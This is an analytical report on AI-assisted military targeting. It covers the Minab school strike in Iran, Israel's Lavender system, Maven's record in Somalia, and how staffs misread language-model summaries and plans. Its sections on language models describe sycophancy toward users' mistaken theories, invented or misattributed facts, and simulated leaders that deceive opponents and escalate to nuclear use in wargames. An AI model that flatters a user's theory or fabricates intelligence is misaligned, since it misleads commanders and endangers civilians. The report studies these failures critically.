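CNN's sources said the databases clearly marked the Iranian target records as needing an update before use. A senior officer had to approve a marked target before it could go on the strike list. Two of the sources said senior commanders approved the targets anyway, for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. One said that Pentagon leaders were pressing everyone to move faster and that Central Command's leadership did not object.

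A warning like this is weak if it appears on a large share of the records. Suppose 600 records carry it, and six of those describe buildings that are now civilian. Bypassing one warning carries a 1 percent risk of approving a strike on a civilian building, which looks tolerable on its own, but a commander who bypasses all 600 approves six such strikes. The commander can't tell from the warnings which six records are dangerous.

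The analyst's 2019 note could have provided that hint. A report of a new wall and a separate entrance at the address is much harder to dismiss than a warning that the file is old. According to CNN, the commanders received the general warning but not the analyst's note.

Requiring a senior signature doesn't solve this. It records who accepted the risk, which is useful afterwards, but the officer who signs knows no more about the building than the analyst who passed the file up. A stricter rule would keep a site off the list until someone had examined a recent image. For a launcher about to fire, that delay could lead to deaths. The case for waiting is much stronger for a fixed site. If the chance of a mistake is 1 percent and a check would reliably reveal it, the check is worthwhile whenever the delay does less than 1 percent of the harm that striking the wrong building would do. Planners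 could answer that waiting would give boats and crews time to leave a naval base once the war began. Even so, it is hard to see how the harm from a delay at Minab could have exceeded that threshold.

The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. According to The Decoder, Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. Jack Shanahan, the general who once oversaw Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. The command may therefore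 not have had enough trained people to act on the bypassed warnings, which makes the lapse look less like one bad decision.

### The missing civilian-protection staff

Until recently, the Pentagon employed people to look for civilians near planned targets. About 200 staff once worked on its programme to prevent and respond to civilian harm. The administration cut around 90 percent of that capacity before the war, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. CNN's sources said the cuts also removed civilian-protection specialists from the teams that develop targets. Bloomberg reported that no member of Central Command's team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

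A full team of ten could not have studied more than 1,000 targets closely in a few days, so it might also have missed the school. But these specialists look for nearby civilians, which gives them reason to check a map of local schools, whereas a targeting officer opens a site's record to check whether it is still a valid target. Such a map is the kind of independent source that the other reviewers apparently lacked. Losing the search for civilians probably mattered more than having nine fewer people to review targets.

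In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its findings cover Minab and a strike the same day that killed 22 people at a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times. The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The finding doesn't depend on what role Maven played, because commanders have to distinguish military from civilian objects whether the false information comes from software or from an old file.

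### Checking tools built after the strike

The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the targeting process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Some targeting experts had proposed a similar check in interviews with the Los Angeles Times, in which software would automatically compare target data with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

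That comparison would probably have caught the Minab school, which was easy to find online. It would be less likely to catch a clinic with no website, and an enemy could list a barracks online as a school, so sending the match to an analyst is wiser than removing the target automatically. The Yeshiva World's account doesn't say how many outdated records the new tools find. Testing them on Minab alone would prove little, since their designers already knew the building was a school. A fairer test would use other buildings that have changed use, including some that are barely mentioned online.

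The tools also make the staff's earlier expectation partly true, so reviewers may look less carefully at whatever Maven leaves unflagged.

Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself. If it flags a building and an analyst removes that target from one plan, the database will keep listing the building as military until someone updates the record. The next planner could select the same building from the database again, with the correction stored somewhere else, as the analyst's note was in 2019.

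## How speed and volume weaken human review

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" about lethal force and AI does not. The law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI to make them (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). A person can therefore approve every strike and still have little chance of catching a mistake. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

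### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

To stop a strike on the wrong target, a reviewer needs evidence independent of the machine's label, time to examine it, a clear idea of what would disqualify the target, and the freedom to refuse. An error can get through if any of these is missing. If each were present for 80 percent of targets, independently of the others, all four would be present for only 41 percent of targets.

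In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a training exercise in which software watching hotel cameras lost a role-player who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. The software moved his camera feed down the list, and another sensor then suggested that he had left the building. An analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the role-player by his uneven walk. The analyst could do this because he had the original video, time to watch it, a second source and something specific to look for.

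Talbert worries more that software removes options before anyone sees them. A commander who sees one highlighted building can approve or reject it, but can't choose a better target that the software filtered out. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the alternatives are visible and the person gives them too little weight.

A reviewer's freedom to refuse a target depends on practical arrangements as well as rank. Talbert writes that approval becomes the default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, and that no screen design will help if hesitation damages careers. He would also have one person find targets and another authorise strikes, so that reviewers do not have to reject their own work.

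### How long each target gets

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One reviewer working without a break would have had 86 seconds for each target. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each, or less than ten minutes if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all had to review every target.

According to CSET, a 20-person team from the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If both teams had handled 1,000 targets a day, the staff time for each target would have fallen from 48 hours to 29 minutes. Much of the time saved had probably been spent moving data between systems, and cutting that work is no loss.

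Palantir's Shyam Sankar made a more extreme comparison in March, in remarks included in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had now done the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. That person would have had 2.4 minutes per target over two 40-hour weeks, or about five minutes over fourteen 12-hour days. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he may have counted only the person who did the planning, not others who checked the results.

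The pace in Iran later fell to between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). Twenty reviewers would have had between 58 and 96 minutes per target. But Vision of Humanity cites a US military goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which would give each of twenty people 72 seconds per decision.

These averages leave out checks made in advance. Planners had chosen many of the first day's targets before the war and could have spent days on some of them, although several such reviews failed to catch the outdated record for the school in Minab. The word "target" can also mean different things, and militaries follow no common standard in what they report, according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). Twenty targets could be aiming points on one airfield, which might need only a single review, or separate houses, which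 each need their own.

If a proper check takes an hour per target, 1,000 targets a day require 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 125 people working eight-hour shifts. If only 20 are on duty, they can properly check 480 targets a day, and the commander must decide whether to hold back the other 520 or strike them after a weaker check.

Speed can also make reviewers less watchful. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023), a legal study that reviews the psychological research, reports that people trust a machine more when they have a heavy workload and when their part in the task is small. Both conditions can apply to an officer who approves a long list of targets, though much of the research comes from aviation and other civilian work.

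### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military used two systems to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Habsora, or "the Gospel", points analysts to buildings and other physical objects, and Lavender points them to people. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced about 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

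The best-known account of Lavender is Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation for the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, based on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched. Being in a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones, for example, could raise a person's score. Commanders set a threshold, and people who scored above it went onto a list of potential targets, which held 37,000 people at its peak.

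About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women. The 20 seconds did not include the separate estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill.

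The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply to The Guardian that April, it said it used no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one, and that the "system" in question was simply a database. A fuller statement (IDF, 2024), updated in October 2026, says that neither tool can be the sole basis for a target, and that an analyst must examine the evidence independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result.

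*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), published in The Washington Post that December, is based on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

| | +972's sources | The Post's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people by likelihood of being a militant | The same | Organises existing intelligence |
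| Check on a person it marks | For junior targets, only that the target is male | Two human-derived sources, cut to one; at times only "male", or nothing | Independent examination by an analyst, then an officer's approval |
| Time | About 20 seconds, for one officer | Three minutes to five hours, for both systems | Not stated |

Kahn and colleagues cite the Post in writing that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. The Post's range of times does show that 20 seconds was not the norm for every target. But its sources also describe strikes with no corroboration of Lavender's prediction, and cases where the only check was that the target was male. These accounts support B.'s description of his own work. One source said that cutting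 the checks in half was acceptable in a war, but that "sometimes they cut all the work".

The two sets of sources may overlap, and Fortune (2024) could not verify what +972's unnamed officers said. Their accounts are also not fully consistent. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, but the army reportedly gave its general approval for Lavender's lists about two weeks in. Either the period of greatest reliance was short, or the officers saw different parts of the campaign.

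Both accounts could be accurate, because much of the IDF's statement describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what people did. The IDF's denial that Lavender predicts anything is harder to accept, because three people told the Post that it produced likelihood scores. In a 2023 lecture that +972 obtained, the head of an Israeli military data-science centre described a machine, which he did not name, that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold.

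Kahn and colleagues' explanation has some merit even if the short checks were common. An officer who follows an order to accept Lavender's label isn't necessarily biased towards the machine, because commanders decided how much evidence to require. But B. did trust it, saying he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair argument for using a score, but a calm second reviewer could also have addressed his concern about grieving soldiers.

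The volume of targets did not by itself make 20-second checks necessary. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If a third of them were on duty at a time and only reviewed targets, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in just over 15 days. Many had other work, so it would have taken longer. Still, most of the pressure seems to have come from the demand for immediate strikes. B. said his superiors shouted for more targets, and that the army lowered the threshold on days when too few people scored high enough.

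Senior commanders also had less chance of catching mistakes because, according to the Post, the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. A commander who saw two findings pointing to the same man could not tell whether they were independent.

### What a 10 percent error rate means

A 10 percent error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were wrongly marked. A sample of several hundred can only estimate that rate. If 400 people were sampled at random, the usual margin of error would put it between 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. Not all of those wrongly marked were attacked, since the list contained potential targets and changed constantly.

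The officers' check for women would have removed few of these errors, because someone who resembles a male militant in the data is usually a man. If a fifth of the wrongly marked people were women, removing them would lower the error rate from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

The reported error rate also depends on the score threshold for marking someone, and it isn't clear which threshold the army used for its sample. In a hypothetical list of 20,000 people, 10 percent are wrongly marked. If the army lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 30 percent are wrongly marked, the list will have 7,100 wrong names, or 19 percent, although the error rate from the original sample will still be 10 percent.

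It is also unclear what counted as correct. The people checking the sample reportedly looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. One source said Lavender's training data included some civil defence workers labelled as operatives. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications. They may also have checked Lavender against the intelligence it was built from, and so repeated its mistakes.

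A correct name could still lead to the wrong person. B. said that militants often gave their phones to a son, a brother or a stranger, and that this caused most of the mistakes. If 90 percent of the names Lavender produced were correct, and 90 percent of those men still had their phones, 81 percent of strikes would target the right person.

The rate also doesn't measure how many of the dead were civilians. The officers said they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior militant. In a hypothetical 100 strikes on family homes, each strike kills the marked person and four civilians, and 10 of the marked people are also civilians. Ninety percent of the labels are right, but 410 of the 500 dead are civilians.

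RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that combining so much intelligence could, in theory, make analysts' decisions much more accurate. But a more accurate method can still wrongly mark more people if it is applied to a much longer list. In earlier wars, analysts built detailed cases against a few dozen senior figures. A method that was wrong half the time on a list of 50 would have wrongly marked 25 people, far fewer than one that was wrong 10 percent of the time on a list of tens of thousands.

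### Civilian deaths after Maven's introduction

The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", and a Palantir spokesperson called Maven critical to protecting civilians in war. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, tested such claims for The Intercept in November, using Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia. Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side.

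| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row is deaths divided by strikes. Strikes rose 2.4-fold and deaths per strike rose by about a third, so most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to roughly 31 in 153, but this is weak evidence because the difference could easily be due to chance.

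A before-and-after comparison also can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without AI. Deaths might even have risen further without Maven. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed.

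The comparison shows that the record in Somalia, one of the first places where the US used Maven, does not support a claim of fewer civilian deaths. It is less informative about today's system, because the early image recognisers were poor and the later platform does much more.

A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. But the military keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided, according to *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars's version of Shabibi's article. The military may not always know either. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. Airwars later established that one of those strikes killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Central Command afterwards said it "did not know" whether AI had been used, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it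 for everything’* (2026).

Shabibi also describes how better detection can lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody still had to find out who was in it.

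### What faster sorting could buy

The case for speed is that software can take over the slow work of gathering data and leave people more time to judge it. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing analysis, and Kahn hopes that handing technical detail to software will let people focus on questions such as whether a strike is legal. Both results are possible, but neither is guaranteed.

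A team that spends an hour on each target might use 58 minutes to gather data and two to judge it, which is close to the split that Project Maven's founding director described. If software cuts the gathering to four minutes and the team handles the same number of targets, it has 56 minutes to judge each one. If it handles five times as many, it has eight minutes for each, which is still longer than before. If it handles ten times as many, it has two minutes for each, the same as before.

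When the number of targets grows, mistaken strikes may rise even if reviewers spend longer on each target. Suppose 10 targets in every 100 are wrong and the original two-minute check catches five of them. At five times the volume, 50 of 500 targets are wrong, and reviewers have to catch 45 to let through no more than before. Their success rate would have to rise from 50 to 90 percent, and spending eight minutes on the same poor evidence is unlikely to achieve that.

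Speed is valuable when people would die during a delay, and Talbert accepts that missile defence may have to run faster than people can follow. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Post that finding and destroying an enemy's capabilities faster makes for a shorter war with fewer casualties. That may hold when the targets are rocket launchers, but it is much less convincing when they are tens of thousands of junior militants, and the war in Gaza had lasted 14 months when the Post quoted him.

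So far, commanders seem to have used much of the saved time on more targets. In Gaza, the rule for checking Lavender's predictions weakened as the lists grew. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon cut most of the staff who could have used extra time to look for civilians. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who still thinks Western militaries must adopt AI, said AI was a game-changer for pace but that he did not think it was one for quality.

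## How language-model outputs are misread in planning and intelligence work

Much of the work of choosing targets consists of reading intelligence reports, comparing plans and writing summaries for commanders. Armed forces now give part of this work to large language models. These models produce finished prose that could pass for a competent colleague's, whereas a radar label such as "hostile" is easy to recognise as a machine's output. The reader has to work out which parts of the prose came from a document, which the model inferred and which it made up.

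### Why confident wording is a poor guide

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. If the system first retrieves documents and adds them to that text, the model can copy facts from them, but it produces invented details by the same procedure. For example, if an analyst asks for a profile of a brigade and the retrieved report gives its location but not its commander, the model may write a sentence that combines the location from the report with a plausible but invented name for the commander.

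A language model may assign nearly equal probabilities to several names, but the analyst sees only the one it outputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a model with a 20 percent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average.

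In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people overestimated how often language models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without making the answers more accurate.

### What is known about military use

Officials have confirmed that the Maven Smart System includes language models but have said little about what the models do there. In a court statement quoted in C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven included xAI's model Grok for missions such as targeting and intelligence, but he didn't explain how operators used it in combat. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* went further and reported that the administration had relied on Grok to direct thousands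 of missile strikes. Stanley was arguing that a setback for xAI would harm national security, so he had reason to stress Grok's importance.

Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said AI tools do a first screen of incoming data to pick out "points of interest" for analysts and do not make targeting decisions. He declined to name the tools (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*).

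Most of the detail about how the military uses language models comes from unnamed people. Albergotti reports that Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* reports that the BBC's sources said Claude and other models helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

The boldest claims are that language models rank targets and write legal justifications for strikes. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested and ranked hundreds of targets, and The Guardian reported that Palantir's system used "automated reasoning" to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Both reports describe the whole system, which includes much software besides language models. Defense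 One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that made Maven easier to operate and did not itself recommend targets. So it is plausible, but not established, that a language model ranked targets or wrote legal arguments. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude played a part in the Minab strike, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

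The models have also changed. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon ordered the model's removal. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Maven had moved to other models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. User preference and speed don't show which model is more accurate, and an analyst who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn this again for its replacements.

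According to Stanley, Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, or about 1.5 billion words. At 250 words a minute, about 12,500 people would each need eight hours to read one day's text. Some of it is surely the same documents processed repeatedly, but staff can't be checking more than a small part of it against the originals.

Some offices now require staff to use AI. One official told Vincent that he refuses to see any staff product that has not been through AI at least once, partly to force people to learn to use it. The rule will give them practice, but as he described it, it doesn't require anyone to check the result against its sources.

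### Invented and misattributed facts

An invented fact is easiest to catch when it is attributed to an invented report, because a search for the report finds nothing. Misattribution is harder to catch because the cited report exists and covers the right subject, but the claim came from a different document or from none. An analyst who checks only that the report exists will pass the error on.

Even with a low error rate per sentence, a long document can still be likely to contain an error. If each of 50 factual sentences has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one is wrong.

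Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, according to CSIS. An analyst can check a label of "tank" against the picture, but has no single source for checking a model's explanation of why a commander moved his tanks. That explanation is an inference, and it may be a poor one even if every fact in it is right.

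### Summaries that drop a caveat

Caveats are easy to cut from a summary because the main point still makes sense without them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. Most of the models produced broader conclusions than the texts supported, even when instructed to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overbroad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for human ones. Those models are now old and the texts were not intelligence reports, but a staff summary involves the same kind of shortening.

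In a hypothetical case, an intelligence officer files a report on a port, a language model summarises it, and a staff officer shortens the summary for a one-page briefing.

| Document | Text |
|---|---|
| Source report | An informant heard from his cousin that the militia had rockets in the port's cold store in March. The informant has not been inside. No imagery confirms the account. |
| Model's summary | Human-source reporting indicates that the militia stored rockets in the port's cold store in March. |
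| Briefing | The militia keeps rockets in the port's cold store. |

The summary omits the cousin and the lack of imagery, though it contains no invented facts. The staff officer has seen only the summary, so she has no reason to think the claim is weak. She drops the date to save space, and the report about March now reads as if it describes the present.

Suppose second-hand accounts like the cousin's are right 60 percent of the time, and in half of cases the militia moves its rockets out of such buildings within a few months. The chance that the rockets are still there is then 30 percent, but after reading the briefing the commander is nearly certain that they are. If another analyst later searches for the cold store and finds the report, the summary and the briefing, they may look like three independent pieces of evidence, although all three depend on the cousin.

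A person could make all of these cuts, and staffs lost caveats long before language models existed. But language models produce far more summaries, and more readers may now see a summary when nobody has read the original.

### What "likely" means

Even if the summary had kept a caveat and called the rockets' presence "likely", readers could still have disagreed about how probable that was. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that wrote it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled asking the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent.

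American intelligence agencies have a written standard in which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, while in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change it means at least 66 percent. A language model learned the word from all kinds of writing, most of which follows no scale. When "likely" appears in its summary, the model may have copied an analyst's judgment, or it may have added the word because cautious reports usually contain it. A calibrated percentage would be clearer, but if the model writes "70 percent", it may have produced the number in the same way as the word.

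A chain of "likely" steps can also mislead. Suppose a unit is likely to have left its base, likely to be heading for the border if it left, likely to be carrying missiles if it is heading there, and likely to fire them if it has them. If each step has a 70 percent probability, the chance that all four are true is 24 percent. A summary that calls the attack "likely" because each step is likely therefore implies a better-than-even chance when the actual chance is about one in four.

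### When agreement looks like confirmation

An analyst who suspects an attack might ask a model how a convoy's movements fit preparations for one. The model will probably find ways in which they do, because she asked for them. She would be wrong to treat the answer as independent support for her theory, since her suspicion shaped the question.

Training can make a language model more likely to agree with an analyst's mistaken theory. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that match their own views. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found that all five adapted their answers to the user's opinions. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. Later models may well do better, but an analyst needs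 to know how often the model she uses agrees with wrong theories.

Suppose an analyst thinks an attack is as likely as not, and a model supports her theory that one is coming. If the model supports 95 percent of right theories and 10 percent of wrong ones, its support raises the probability of an attack to 90 percent. If it supports 95 percent of right theories but 70 percent of wrong ones, the same answer raises the probability only to 58 percent. She can't tell from one answer which kind of model she is using, since both would produce the same persuasive paragraph.

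If planners ask a model for the legal basis of a strike they already want, they will probably get a well-written argument in favour, even if the opposite argument is stronger. This is worrying in legal review because a commander's lawyer has to be able to conclude that a strike is unlawful.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has run the most relevant public tests, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. In each trial, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one part of battle planning, and military crews work on the same kinds of problem with and without the tools. The tools generate courses of action, or candidate plans for a commander to choose from. The Air Force has not said which tools use language models, so the results are evidence about machine-written plans in general.

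The table's DASH 2 figures come from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, and its DASH 3 figures come from Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match an aircraft and weapon to a target | Plan operations that could involve air, sea, space and cyber forces |
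| People alone | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48 percent of plans viable |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute; 97 percent viable for the best tool |

In DASH 2, some of the machine's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a target under cloud. Such a plan can look complete, and an officer would have to know both the weapon and the weather to see the problem. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the software was about as accurate as people and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent in one case.

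That is encouraging for the developers, but crews would still have to find the bad plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of those 300 would be bad. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review the plans for one problem. In practice, software would have to narrow the list first, so the officer would also depend on the software's ranking.

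The DASH 3 result is more impressive but has limits, which Colonel John Ohlund, the project's director, described to Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of background reading and one hour to work under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97 percent tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and background text beforehand so that its software could use them. Ohlund said no tool was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

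The comparison is also between the best tool and typical human performance. Seven teams built tools, and the average tool may have done much worse than the winner. People working on familiar problems with their usual data would probably have done better than 48 percent. Even so, a gap of 49 points is large, and these advantages seem unlikely to explain all of it.

Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, or facts invented by the model. A short, prepared set of documents makes invention less likely and easier to spot, but an intelligence staff works with a vast and contradictory collection. The DASH 3 simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The exercise therefore doesn't show whether the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy targets.

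Participants came to trust the tools more as the trial went on. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Treating them as a starting point is sensible if the crew knows which parts need work. The Air Force has not reported how often crews found the faults in a bad plan. That rate would be a better measure of the risk of misreading than the tools' accuracy.

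Later trials have produced fewer numbers. After a larger trial in May 2026, Ohlund said that decisions were much faster and that analysis was continuing (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command decisions, but they make it harder to say what share of plans is right.

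### Wargames and changing advice

Wargames can test models on strategic choices. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but the models could be more aggressive and differed on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its choices. When models simulated the players' discussion, the simulated players agreed far too readily. A staff that used such a simulation to look for objections to its plan would find few, and might take the agreement as evidence that the plan was good.

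Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to give advice in their own words and measured how far the meaning varied between answers. All five were inconsistent, and some answers to the same question had almost nothing in common. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning often caused more inconsistency than the randomness in how models pick words. If a model would recommend a blockade in six of ten runs and negotiations in the other four, an officer who asks once sees only one of these recommendations, presented as the obvious choice.

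*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three models from 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. All three are now well out of date. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever chose to give in. The models' reasoning was sophisticated and included attempts to deceive opponents and predict their moves. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more when there was a deadline, so a detail of the set-up that a staff officer might barely notice could change the model's advice.

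Payne's results do not show that a model in a headquarters would push its users towards nuclear war. His models played leaders in a game with no real deaths, which is a different task from giving a staff officer options. They also acted on their own choices, whereas an officer can discard a bad recommendation, ask a colleague about it or never show it to the commander. Agreement with human experts does not prove that a model's answers are good either, since nobody knows the right answer to an imaginary crisis.

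To learn how staffs misread language-model outputs, researchers would have to give working officers summaries and plans with known faults, along with the source documents and a normal workload, and count how many of the faults reached the commander.

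## Interface designs that help people catch machine errors

An interface is the means by which an operator and a machine exchange information, such as screens, alarms and buttons. A good one can reveal an error before anyone acts on it. According to Kahn and colleagues, governments are still working out which methods best reduce automation bias. Researchers have tested several designs, mostly on civilians in simulated tasks. Some of these designs help, but nearly all take up the operator's time or attention, and a few make people more willing to accept wrong advice.

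### Showing the plan, the reasons and the expected result

An operator who sees only a machine's recommendation has little basis for rejecting it. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), by Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposes three levels of information that a machine should show. Level 1 is what the machine is doing and plans to do. Level 2 is the reasons for its actions and plans, including the limits it is working within. Level 3 is the predicted outcome and how uncertain it is. For a drone about to search a harbour, level 1 would be the route. Level 2 might be that the route avoids a known missile battery, and level 3 might be an 80 percent chance of finishing before dark, with the wind as the main uncertainty.

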